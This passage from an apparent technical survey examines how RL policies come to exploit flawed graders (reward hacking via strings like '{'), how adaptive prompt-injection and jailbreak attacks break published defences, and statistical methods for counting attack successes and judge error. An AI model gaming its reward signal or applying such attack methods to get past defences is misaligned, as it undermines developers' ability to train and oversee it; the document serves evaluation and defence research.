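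The 16.0% average is uncertain, since ten runs ended anywhere from 2% to 56%. The trend is more certain, because more sharing led to more exploitation at every learning rate where training converged. It also suggests that strings like "{" are so dangerous because a policy can learn one once and use it on every prompt. A grader that makes a different mistake on each question offers no such shortcut, even if its total error rate is the same.

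*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) also found that training outcomes are hard to predict from a grader's overall error rate. According to Gupta and Joshi's description of the experiment, wrongly rewarding responses that contained "python" cut accuracy on arithmetic tasks from 85.6% to 0.6%, while wrongly rewarding the opener "Certainly" left it at 64.3%. The damage depended on how often the policy wrote the trigger at the start of training, multiplied by the advantage the trigger gave it.

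### Blocking one pattern

If a tester finds a string that a grader accepts, the obvious fix is to add a rule that rejects it. Lyu and colleagues simulated this in four runs, each of which repeated an earlier run with one pattern blocked. They again recorded their predictions before starting.

In two runs, blocking the pattern with the highest false-positive rate did not change which pattern the policy exploited first, because the policy had been moving toward another one. In the other two, blocking the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps, and the policy exploited a different pattern instead.

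Exposure predicted the new outcome in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none. In the fourth run, exposure predicted the fake system notice, which the grader accepted on 30% of problems. But the grader was already accepting 26% of the policy's responses, so the notice had almost no advantage and never spread. The condition $f>q$ explains this failure better than exposure does.

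### What happens after the first exploit

Exposure describes the policy before training, so it becomes outdated once an exploit spreads. In three of the four two-pattern runs where the favourite had the lower false-positive rate, the other pattern later replaced it. The replacement began 10 steps after the first exploit had become established in one case, and 130 steps after in another. Before training, the replacement patterns had exposures of 0.89 to 1.46 rewarded responses per step, whereas the lowest exposure for any exploited pattern in the main runs was 1.92.

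The group average also explains this. When nearly all responses are "{", the share accepted in each group approaches 69%, the grader's acceptance rate for "{". A correct answer or an exploit with a lower acceptance rate then offers no improvement, but "Thought process:", at 86%, does. In the fourth run, the better-accepted pattern had already disappeared from the policy's responses, so it couldn't take over.

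In five of the six two-pattern runs, the policy apparently ended with the exploit that the grader accepted more often. The false-positive rate may therefore be the better guide to which exploit a long run ends with, provided the policy still writes the pattern. A developer who stops training at the first sign of exploitation needs to know the exposure, while one who doesn't notice the exploitation also needs the false-positive rate.

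### From seeded to natural exploits

All these predictions concern one 1.5-billion-parameter policy on math problems with whole-number answers. The policy's propensities were also artificial. The exploited patterns had at least about 70 times as much exposure as the unseeded policy could have given all 14 patterns combined, and the control runs showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

Natural exploitation can take much longer to appear. Huang, Zeng and colleagues drew 8,192 responses per step, so their policy had generated about 3.7 million responses by the time it exploited the fine-tuned grader. A run by Lyu and colleagues ended after 76,800 responses. The threshold of 1.92 rewarded responses per step also can't be assumed to hold for larger batches, because each response usually has a smaller weight in the update.

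A sample of 4,000 responses may also miss a pattern that matters in a long training run. Even if the pattern never appears in the sample, its expected rewards could be as high as 0.19 per step at Lyu and colleagues' batch size. At that rate, their timing rule predicts exploitation at about step 1,500, though this extrapolates far beyond the runs the rule was based on.

EleutherAI has tried to estimate how often such rare behaviour occurs using importance sampling, which samples rare responses more often and then corrects for the oversampling. Early in training, the estimates were too low by orders of magnitude, but their trend perfectly separated the kinds of exploit that later emerged from those that didn't. The group has not yet validated the method in reinforcement learning runs with unpredictable exploits.

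None of this helps with a pattern nobody has thought to look for. Lyu and colleagues could measure propensity only because they had a detector for each of the 14 patterns. The policy described earlier, which refused requests by inventing usage rules, would have matched none of them.

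## Language model defences re-tested with attacks fitted to each one

The best-documented evidence that fixed tests overstate robustness comes from defences of chat models and agents against jailbreaks or prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction that an outsider plants in an email, web page or file so that an agent reading it does something its user never asked for.

The problem was already familiar from image classifiers. As Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) recount in *AutoDojo*, Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 that many defences with high reported robustness failed once attackers adapted to them. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences whose designers had already run adaptive tests, which showed that an adaptive test can still be too weak.

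### Twelve published defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested twelve language model defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025). Three of the defences add instructions to the prompt, three retrain the model, four filter text, and two rely on a check hidden from the attacker. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the team chose the kind of attacker they expected to do best, with options including automated search, reinforcement learning, gradients and human competitors.

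The attacks then succeeded in about 90% of cases or more against ten of the twelve defences. The success rate against Meta-SecAlign, a retrained model, rose from a reported 2% to 96%. The filter PIGuard had the lowest rate, at 71%. For the twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, the team measured how accurately the model performed a task that the attacker had substituted for the user's. The model's accuracy on that task was over 80%, about the same as with no defence.

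Nasr and colleagues warn that these rates cannot be used to rank the defences, because the benchmarks differed. Seven of the defences can be compared more fairly on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated office and travel tasks. The fixed attack was one template supplied with the benchmark. The search could query the defended system up to 800 times per scenario, and one success was enough to count the scenario as a successful attack.

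| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

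The template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence installed, so it could not show whether any defence helped there. The search could, and its results suggest that Spotlighting gives GPT-5 Mini some protection and Gemini almost none. PIGuard lowered the search's success rate on Gemini from 100% to 71%, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 74% to 39%.

The search had many more tries than the template, so fitting the attack to the defence doesn't explain the whole gap. Fitting probably explains most of the gap for PIGuard, because a filter presumably classifies the same text the same way each time, and repeating the template would have gained little. The successful searches were also short, with a median of 46 queries against PIGuard on Gemini and between 13 and 30 in the other Gemini rows.

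Query counts can show an effect that is not clear from success rates. Meta-SecAlign is a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B. With no other defence, the retraining lowered the search's success rate only from 100% to 96%, but it raised the median number of queries from 14 to 37.

More than 500 people also attacked these systems in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that the search had also attempted, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. This compares many people with a single run of the search. The best individual who tried all 29 scored 75%, and two others who tried them all did worse than the search.

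In the same competition, only 0.4% of submissions succeeded against MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning turned on, yet the competitors beat every challenge. Many submissions came from beginners, and the rules rewarded short attacks, so the rate per submission is weak evidence of what a determined expert could do.

### Attackers that gamed their own score

An automated attacker tries to raise a score that is a proxy for defeating the defence. Nasr and colleagues found that their attackers sometimes raised the score without succeeding. In tests of a defence called StruQ, the attacker learned to raise its score by exploiting a general tendency of language models, so the higher score was not meaningful evidence about StruQ.

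The team checked all its attacks by hand to make sure none exploited the scoring. Without this check, an adaptive test can overstate an attack's success, and the risk grows as the attacker gets better at optimizing. Even AgentDojo's programmed checks sometimes failed, and human judges had to settle appeals from competitors.

### A separate attacker for each defended model

Several defence papers from 2026 train a new attacker against every model they compare. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) does this for four versions of Qwen3.6-27B: the original and one retrained with each of Meta-SecAlign, GRPO and the paper's own method, SecOPD. SecOPD teaches a model to respond to text containing an injection as the original model would respond to the same text without the injection.

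| Version | Fixed attacks | Basic adaptive attack | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.4% | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 5.5% | 94.0% |
| GRPO | 15.0% | 2.3% | 61.2% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 0.2% | 9.0% |

The fixed rate counts an example as broken if any of six templates works. The last column covers 1,024 examples and counts each as broken if any of ten tries works. Ten tries is close enough to six that the extra tries are unlikely to explain Meta-SecAlign's rise from 28.9% to 94.0%.

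The basic adaptive attack accounts for the model's prompt format but is not trained against the defended model. Its success rate against Meta-SecAlign is 5.5%, lower than that of the fixed templates. Although this test can truthfully be called adaptive, reporting it alone would miss nearly all of the model's weakness.

All three tests rank the four versions in the same order. Someone using the fixed test to choose a version would have picked the right one but greatly overestimated how much protection Meta-SecAlign offers.

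SecOPD's 9.0% attack success rate shows that an adaptive test can also support a defence. The same training procedure produced an attacker that broke the undefended model on 97.9% of examples, so a generally weak attacker probably does not explain the low rate. The defended model also kept its average score on ordinary benchmarks, at 88.1%. This check is needed because a model could resist injections by ignoring all outside text, which would make it useless.

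The 9.0% rate reflects only ten tries per example. If every example were equally vulnerable, 100 tries would raise it to about 61%. The judging rule was also strict, since an attack counted only if two language models agreed in all six of their verdicts. Human reviewers agreed with all 300 labels they checked, but those labels came from a fixed-attack run. Peng and colleagues also tested agents only with a fixed attack, on which SecOPD scored 4.7% and Meta-SecAlign 5.5%. Given the trained attacker's results against Meta-SecAlign elsewhere, those figures are weak evidence that SecOPD protects agents.

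Ma and colleagues found another defence that held. They took five defences that had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on GPT-4o-mini and ran a small-budget search for attacks against each. The search raised the success rate against four of them, including PIGuard, where it rose from 0% to 28.0%. It did not raise the rate against Progent, which restricts what an agent may do instead of trying to recognize malicious text.

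### Two defences that changed places

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares two ways of training a model to behave the same with and without an attack in its prompt. One trains it to give the same output, and the other trains it to have the same internal activations just before it starts to respond. The table gives success rates for prompt injections on one benchmark, AlpacaFarm.

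| Model | Output training, fixed | Output training, adaptive | Activation training, fixed | Activation training, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.6% | 57.4% | 39.3% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.5% | 94.4% | 0.7% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.0% | 80.6% | 0.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 3.1% | 98.1% | 2.0% | 96.3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 17.8% | 42.6% | 34.2% | 49.5% |

On GPT-OSS-20B, output training looks better than activation training under fixed attacks but worse under adaptive ones. It also did better on the study's two other fixed benchmarks, so the fixed result wasn't limited to AlpacaFarm. The adaptive rates come from 108 examples, and their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (48.0% to 66.3% for output training and 28.5% to 46.4% for activation training).

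The reversals between models are larger. Under fixed attacks, Qwen3-8B with output training looks much safer than GPT-OSS-20B with activation training, with failure rates of 2.5% and 39.3%. Under adaptive attacks, the trained Qwen3-8B is barely safer than an undefended Qwen3-8B, which failed on 96.3% of examples, while the rate for GPT-OSS-20B barely changes, at 37.0%.

Part of the change in rank may come from how successes were counted. The fixed rates average over single tries with four templates, whereas the adaptive rates count a success if any of eight tries works. Extra tries alone can reverse a ranking, as they did for the jailbreak methods discussed earlier. Shah and colleagues made 864 attempts on the test examples for each defended model, and the share that succeeded would help separate the effect of extra tries from the effect of fitting the attack to the defence.

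Against GPT-OSS-20B defended with activation training, the trained attacker did no better in eight tries than the average template did in one. That attacker had been trained on about 19,200 responses, so training doesn't guarantee a stronger attack than the ready-made templates. A tester who runs both should report the higher success rate for each defence.

Activation training failed on most examples against another threat but held up much better against jailbreaks. Trained attackers broke undefended versions of Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-reasoning on 100% and 97% of harmful requests respectively, but on none after activation training. After output training, they still succeeded on 30% and about 15%. This adaptive test supports activation training less strongly than these rates suggest, because the attackers trained on only about 1,800 responses per model.

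### The same attacker at two strengths

Peng and colleagues trained their attacker with PISmith, a published method. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also used PISmith, which succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 12.5% of the time, compared with 94.0% in the SecOPD tests. The test with the lower rate used a different model and benchmark, and allowed the attacker only 80 queries and one final attempt.

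This version of the attack was much weaker, breaking the undefended model in 25.0% of cases, compared with 97.9% in the SecOPD tests. Six adaptive attacks on Qwen3-4B had an average success rate of 2.92% against RETA, He and colleagues' own defence, and only 32.1% with no defence. The 2.92% is lower than the 9.0% for SecOPD, but RETA also faced much weaker attacks.

In their tests on Qwen3-4B, PIGuard reduced the average success rate of fixed attacks from 33.3% to 3.3%. Adaptive attacks succeeded 32.1% of the time on average without PIGuard and 33.8% with it. The two kinds of attack were about equally strong against the undefended model, so greater general strength can't easily explain why the adaptive ones did so much better against PIGuard. However, the adaptive tests used 40 cases chosen for their vulnerability, while the fixed tests used 420.

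### What carries over to reward models

Tests of reward models also need an undefended baseline, because a low success rate against a repaired model means little unless the same attacker, with the same budget, succeeds against the original. Checking successes by hand matters at least as much, because no program can establish whether an essay is poor, whereas software can usually establish whether an agent in AgentDojo sent a particular email.

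The findings on retraining probably also apply to reward models. Nasr and colleagues note that image classifiers gained meaningful robustness only when developers searched for new attacks throughout training, and only against the kinds of attack they had searched for. Retraining on one attacker's output can be too narrow. When He and colleagues added examples from a single trained attacker to a defence's training data, the success rate of one unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The added examples were concentrated on two templates, and Adv-RM's examples seem to have been too alike in a similar way.

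A chat model's defence often reveals only whether an attack worked. Nasr and colleagues found that a search using only this signal cannot measure its progress and is almost guessing, so they had another language model rate each attempt from 1 to 10. Most reward models, by contrast, return a continuous score, which shows an attacker whether each small change helped, though graders that answer YES or NO reveal less.

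A reward model's continuous score makes it easier for an attacker to find high-scoring responses, but a high score alone doesn't make a response an exploit. The attacker also needs evidence that the response is bad, such as a low score from the second reward model in Adv-RM. An attack on an agent doesn't need this evidence, because it succeeds when the agent takes the forbidden action.

The number of queries differs even more. The search against chat defences stopped at 800 queries per scenario, whereas the policies in the training runs described earlier produced tens of thousands to millions of responses. A company can ban strangers from its chat model or limit how often they query it, but it can't do the same to a policy in training, because the policy learns from its queries to the reward model.

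## Counting rules compared: chance, judge error and sample size

Researchers who attack reward models have counted successes in at least five ways. These rules differ in what a response must outscore and in how testers establish that it is poor.

| Rule | Example | Required proxy score | Required gold quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pair order | Adv-RM, standard rule | Above that of an ordinary response | Below that of the same response |
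| Z-score thresholds | Adv-RM, strict rule | Above the average of ordinary responses | More than 1.96 standard deviations below their average |
| Above a reference | TOMPA | Above that of GPT-5's answer | Assumed low, because the text is gibberish |
| Accepted though wrong | Short strings given to graders | High enough for a YES | A wrong answer |
| Matched pair | RewardHackBench | At least equal to that of the good original | Lower than the original's by design |

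### Ten responses under five rules

In an invented example, an attacker takes ten good solutions to one mathematics problem and adds a serious or trivial flaw to each. Ordinary responses to the problem average 6 on proxy score and 7 on gold quality, and the one used for comparison has exactly those scores. The standard deviation of ordinary responses' gold quality is 1.5, so the z-score rule requires a gold quality below 4.06. The reference answer has a proxy score of 8, and the grader's threshold for YES is 7.

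| | Proxy | Original's proxy | Gold | Final answer | Wrong order | Z-scores | Reference | Accepted | Matched pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 8.0 | 1 | Wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 8 | Right | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| 3 | 8.2 | 8.6 | 6 | Right | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| 4 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 3 | Wrong | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| 5 | 7.2 | 7.0 | 5 | Wrong | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |
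| 6 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 6 | Right | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| 7 | 6.4 | 7.4 | 6 | Right | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| 8 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 5 | Wrong | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| 9 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 2 | Wrong | – | – | – | – | – |
| 10 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 8 | Right | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| **Success rate** | | | | | **70%** | **20%** | **30%** | **30%** | **60%** |

The success rate for the same reward model, attacker and responses ranges from 20% to 70%, depending on the counting rule. Two rules can give the same rate but count different responses. The reference rule and the accepted-though-wrong rule both give 30%, but only response 1 counts under both.

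Some of the successes are harmless. Response 2 is a good answer that outscores the reference, and response 10 counts as a matched-pair success only because the reward model underrates its original even more. The z-score rule does not count response 5 as a success, even though it ends in a wrong answer, because its working is mostly sound.

### Good answers with low scores

Response 10 has the lowest proxy score of the ten, although none of the others has higher gold quality. Underrated responses like this aren't exploits, because a policy gains nothing by producing them, but underrating them does harm because training steers the policy away from them.

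*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) counts as errors both good responses that the reward model underrates and poor responses that it overrates. Its method, REFORM, builds responses one token at a time. To find an underrated good response, REFORM uses a policy that writes good responses and picks tokens that lower the reward model's score, choosing from the policy's five most probable next tokens. To find an overrated poor response, it uses a policy trained on reversed preferences and picks tokens that raise the score.

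A REFORM failure must meet two criteria. The response must clearly be good or clearly be poor, and the reward model's score must contradict this. For a good response $y_+$, a poor response $y_-$ and altered versions $y'_+$ and $y'_-$, the second criterion is

$$R(x,y'_+)<R(x,y_-)\quad\text{or}\quad R(x,y_+)<R(x,y'_-).$$

In one set of tests, two methods that altered responses without consulting the reward model found poor responses that it overrated but failed to find good ones that it underrated. A reward model's results in one direction may therefore be weak evidence about the other.

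Pathmanathan and Huang check the first criterion by having two language models rate how harmful the altered response is. This lets in some doubtful cases, such as one where a user asks what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. REFORM's altered "good" response, a garbled refusal, scores −3.56, and the "poor" response, which suggests dirt or cat litter, scores 0.73. The refusal is harmless but useless, so many people might agree with the reward model.

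Their success rate for good responses is the share of prompts on which the altered version scores below the original poor response. The formula doesn't require the reward model to have ordered the original pair correctly. Before any repair, their reward models ordered 63.28% of ordinary test pairs correctly on one dataset and 68.75% on another. An attacker that returned the good response unchanged would therefore have a success rate of about 37% on the first and 31% on the second.

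### What chance alone produces

The noise floor for pairs depends on how closely proxy and gold scores agree. Suppose the two scores are jointly normal across ordinary responses, with correlation $r$. For two such responses, let $d_R$ be the difference in proxy score and $d_G$ the difference in gold score, each divided by its standard deviation. The differences have the same correlation as the scores, so

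$$d_G=r\,d_R+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,e,$$

where $e$ is a standard normal variable independent of $d_R$.

If $d_R$ and $e$ are the coordinates of a point, all directions from the origin are equally likely. One line through the origin separates positive from negative values of $d_R$, and another does the same for $d_G$. The lines cross at an angle of $\arccos r$. The proxy orders the pair wrongly when the two differences have opposite signs, which happens in two opposite wedges between the lines. Together the wedges cover $2\arccos r$ of the full $2\pi$, so

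$$P(\text{wrong order})=\frac{\arccos r}{\pi}.$$

| Correlation between proxy and gold | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 14% |
| 0.95 | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.8, an ordinary response chosen for having a higher proxy score than the comparison response will meet Adv-RM's standard rule about 20% of the time. An ordinary response chosen at random will meet it about 10% of the time, because it must also happen to have the higher proxy score. Chance alone could produce standard-rule rates as high as those for TextFooler (18.8%) and ordinary over-optimization (7.59%) at this correlation, although the true correlation for those responses may differ.

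These figures are for ordinary responses, and an attack can do worse than chance. In the same test, Bukharin and colleagues also tried StyleAdv, which rewrites responses in styles such as Shakespearean English, and it never succeeded.

The strict rule has a much lower noise floor. If proxy and gold scores are independent, half of all responses have an above-average proxy score and 2.5% have a gold z-score below −1.96, so 1.25% meet both conditions by chance. If any of 50 independent tries may count, the rate rises to

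$$1-(1-0.0125)^{50}\approx47\%.$$

That figure assumes the tester checks the gold quality of all 50 responses. If the tester checks only the response with the highest proxy score, the rate is about 2.5%. That response almost certainly has an above-average proxy score, but its gold quality is still random.

Independence means the reward model's scores contain no information about quality. This may be nearly true of very strange text but not of ordinary responses. If scores and quality have a correlation of 0.8, the strict rule's noise floor is about 0.004% for one try and 0.2% for at least one success in 50 tries.

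Testers will rarely know the correlation or whether the scores are normally distributed, so they should measure the noise floor directly. The unattacked baseline described earlier does this if it uses the same number of tries as the attack and the same method of choosing among them. Testers should report its success rate beside the attack's.

A high noise floor also weakens the evidence from a failed attack. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives illustrative figures for an attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If this attack fails once, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the attack instead appears to succeed against 85% of safe systems, one failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. The success rate on unsafe systems is measured by running the attack on a system known to be vulnerable,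 and Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report it.

### Correcting for judge error

Let $a$ be the true success rate. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real exploits that it recognizes, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of other responses that it wrongly counts as exploits. The observed rate combines the exploits it catches with the responses it miscounts:

$$\text{observed rate}=\text{TPR}\cdot a+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-a).$$

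Solving for the true rate gives

$$a=\frac{\text{observed rate}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating a disease's prevalence from an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction assumes the TPR is higher than the FPR.

Judge error tends to make low rates look too high and high rates too low. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an example with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, where the observed rate is too high if the true rate is below 75% and too low if it is above. Such a judge also shrinks differences, so two reward models whose true rates differ by ten points appear to differ by only six.

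Judge error can be large. Adv-RM's success rate on Llama-Nemotron 70B was 83% according to human judges but 24% according to Llama 405B. If Llama 405B had no false positives, it caught about 29% (24/83) of the true exploits, though sampling error in the two rates makes anything from about 19% to 38% plausible. If Llama 405B had false positives, its true positive rate (TPR) was lower.

The correction fails if testers measure a judge's error rates on one target and apply them to another. On Nemotron 340B, the success rate was 82% with Llama 405B as the judge and 79% with human judges. If the human rate is exact, Llama 405B must have recognized at least 77% of the exploits there, even if it also wrongly counted every failed attack. Applying the 29% recognition rate from Llama-Nemotron 70B would give Nemotron 340B an impossible success rate of about 280%.

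Judge error rates also vary with the attack. Against Llama-Nemotron 70B, TextFooler's success rate was 27% when judged by DeepSeek-R1 and 13% when judged by humans. For over-optimization, the rates were 7% and 24%. If we again treat the human rates as exact, DeepSeek-R1's FPR was at least 16% for TextFooler and at most 9% for over-optimization. These bounds are rough because each human sample contained only about 50 pairs.

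Success rates may not be comparable across targets even when the judge is equally accurate on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the observed rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge has a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each target and attack method.

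Correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can make a comparison less accurate than leaving the scores uncorrected. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two language models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. In a judge's raw verdicts, Gemma was 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates increased that deficit to 33.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval entirely below zero. The judge's TPR exceeded its FPR by only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's, and the correction divides by this difference, so a small value magnifies any error. Using separate error rates for each model produced an interval that included the true difference, but it ranged from Gemma being 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead.

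A method called PPI++ did better. It starts with human labels on a sample of each model's own answers, then adjusts them by the difference between the judge's average verdict on all the answers and on the labelled sample. The adjustment gets almost no weight when the judge is uninformative. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but its 14.9-point gap was too large. To apply the same approach to reward-model attacks, people would label a random sample of responses from each combination of target and attack, including responses the judge rejected.

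### Exploits that also fool the judge

When an exploit fools the judge as well as the target, as may have happened in the Adv-RM tests, it isn't counted, and the correction for judge error may not fix the omission. Lee and colleagues showed that the correction still works when the share of good responses differs between the human-labelled set and the test, but only if the judge's error rates stay the same. An attacker can change those rates by changing what the poor responses look like.

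*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured judge errors on jailbreaks. People labelled 6,642 chat-model responses that an automatic judge had already marked as harmful. By the paper's counts, 1,437 of them (22%) were harmful, though its text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses. On a balanced subset, four other judges did little better than chance. The HarmBench classifier, one of the four, was 45% accurate on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to unmodified requests and 58% accurate on Gemma 27B's. The sample leaves out the plain refusals that most judges get right, so these figures describe difficult cases, not the judges' overall accuracy.

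The paper corrects success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of its reported successes that are real. In one comparison, this moved the attack with the highest reported rate to last place. But the correction only removes false successes, so it can never raise a rate. It would have moved Llama 405B's 24% even further from the human figure of 83%.

Asking several judges doesn't solve the problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Judges that were right 51% to 59% of the time overall were right only 17% to 30% of the time on responses that all the other judges got wrong. If their errors had been independent, their accuracy on those responses would have been about the same as their overall accuracy.

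A judge can also report a false success by counting a failure other than the one the attack was meant to cause. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, trained an attacker against the safeguards of a financial-services model, using the language model Opus 4.8 as judge. They picked out 274 reported successes where the judge's explanation suggested this error. One of the researchers reviewed them by hand and found that all were false. Because the team had chosen suspicious cases, the result doesn't show how common such errors are.

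The study also shows why agreement with an established judge is a poor test of a new one. A small model trained on Opus's verdicts agreed with Opus on 92.3% of held-out attacks, but this training also teaches the model to copy Opus's mistakes. Another model agreed with Opus only 80.3% of the time, yet it correctly rejected 223 of the 274 false successes. In reward-model tests, false successes matter most when a study reports a rate for one named exploit, because a response may be poor for some other reason.

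### What 0 or 128 successes out of 128 can show

Bukharin and colleagues report a standard error of 0.00 for Adv-RM's 100% success rate on 128 prompts. The usual formula, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, gives zero whenever the observed rate is 0% or 100%, however small the sample, so it can't measure the uncertainty in such results.

A better limit comes from asking how high the true rate could be without making the result very unlikely. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no successes on $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the one-sided 95% upper limit,

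$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

| Successes | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 5.8% |
| 0 of 128 | 2.3% |
| 0 of 520 | 0.57% |
| 0 of 2,100 | 0.14% |

The same calculation applies to failures, so 128 successes out of 128 are compatible with a true rate as low as 97.7%. That hardly changes the conclusion about the reward model Adv-RM attacked. But when none of 128 attempts succeeds, the upper limit of 2.3% could be far too high for a developer who plans to train against the reward model. In the experiments by Lyu, Zhao and Qin, exploitation took hold when as few as 1.92 of the 256 responses in each training step, or 0.75%, were expected to be wrongly rewarded. A rate of 2.3% would mean about six per step. Ruling out a rate of 0.75% takes about 400 responses without a single exploit.

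Even large tests often miss rarer exploits. Kaur calculates that if the true success rate is 0.1%, a test with 520 prompts has a 59% chance of producing no successes, and that lowering this chance to 5% takes 2,995 prompts. Finding no successes is much stronger evidence against higher rates, because at a true rate of 1% the same test would produce none only 0.5% of the time.

Comparing two rates requires more data than putting a limit on one. Kaur estimates that a test needs about 3,700 prompts for each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a repair has halved a 1% success rate.

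These calculations assume independent trials, but several responses to one prompt often succeed or fail together. Kaur describes a standard adjustment, which divides the number of responses by

$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of responses per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two responses to the same prompt. In the TOMPA run where 48 of the 57 failures fell on six prompts, $\rho$ was at least 0.83. With eight responses per prompt, the 800 responses therefore contained about as much information as 118 independent ones. A run with no successes can't provide an estimate of $\rho$, because its outcomes don't vary.

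The confidence limits also leave out chance differences between attacker training runs. When one trained attacker writes all the responses, the limits apply only to that attacker's performance on new prompts, and another run might produce a better or worse attacker. Kaur therefore counts an entire adaptive campaign as one trial, however many queries it makes. By that count, at 95% confidence, one failed campaign is compatible with a method that succeeds in 95% of campaigns, and three failures in a row with one that succeeds in 63%.

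## Budgets and attackers compared: converting units and matching strength

Kaur counts a whole attack campaign as one trial, which treats a campaign of ten queries the same as one of a million. To compare success rates, a tester needs to know how much effort each attacker made and how capable it was. Researchers report effort in at least eight units, many of which can't be converted into one another. Capability is harder to measure, because the measures that predict success for one kind of attacker don't predict it for another.

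### Building an attacker and using it

Many attacks cost effort twice. The attacker trains or searches before the test begins, then spends more effort on each test prompt. If building the attacker costs $F$ and each of $n$ prompts costs $c$, the average cost per prompt is

$$\frac{F}{n}+c.$$

Papers often report either responses per prompt or training compute, but not both. Adv-RM, for example, uses fewer responses per prompt than TextFooler, but Bukharin and colleagues used 192 GPU-hours to train each Adv-RM attacker, while TextFooler needs no training. That training comes to 1.5 GPU-hours per prompt when spread over 128 test prompts, and would come to 69 GPU-seconds per prompt over 10,000.

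An outsider who wants to get one bad document past a reward model cares about the effort needed for a single success. A developer who plans to train a policy cares more about $F$, because the training run is itself the attack. In Bukharin and colleagues' set-up, training the attacker and ordinary policy training each take 192 GPU-hours. This suggests stating a building budget as a multiple of the compute used in the training run that the reward model will have to withstand. If an attack with a hundredth of that compute fails, the failure offers little reassurance, while an attack with a hundred times as much may find exploits that the policy would never reach.

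### What each unit leaves out

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Scores or verdicts requested from the target | The target's size, the length of the text, and any other models the attacker consults |
| Samples per prompt | Responses written to one test prompt | Earlier training, and the method of choosing among the samples |
| Forward and backward passes | Runs through the target to get a score or a gradient | The target's size and the length of the text |
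| Training steps | Updates to the attacker | The number of responses in each step |
| Computing time | Hours on a stated kind of processor | How fully the attack used the processor |
| Floating-point operations (FLOPs) | Arithmetic operations by all the models involved | Waiting, memory limits and human work |
| Length cap | The longest response allowed | The number of tries |
| KL divergence | The change in the distribution of responses | The effort needed to find that change |

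Nguyen and colleagues point out that helper models, evaluators, gradients and long responses all use resources that aren't included in a count of the target's responses. For example, when Adv-RM attacked Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model, it also sent each response to a 70-billion-parameter one. Since the computation needed to score a text is roughly proportional to a model's size, about 72% of the scoring computation went to the larger model, which isn't included in a count of queries to the target.

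Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, put different jailbreaks on one scale by counting FLOPs. They use a standard approximation for a forward pass through a model with $N$ parameters and a text of $L$ tokens:

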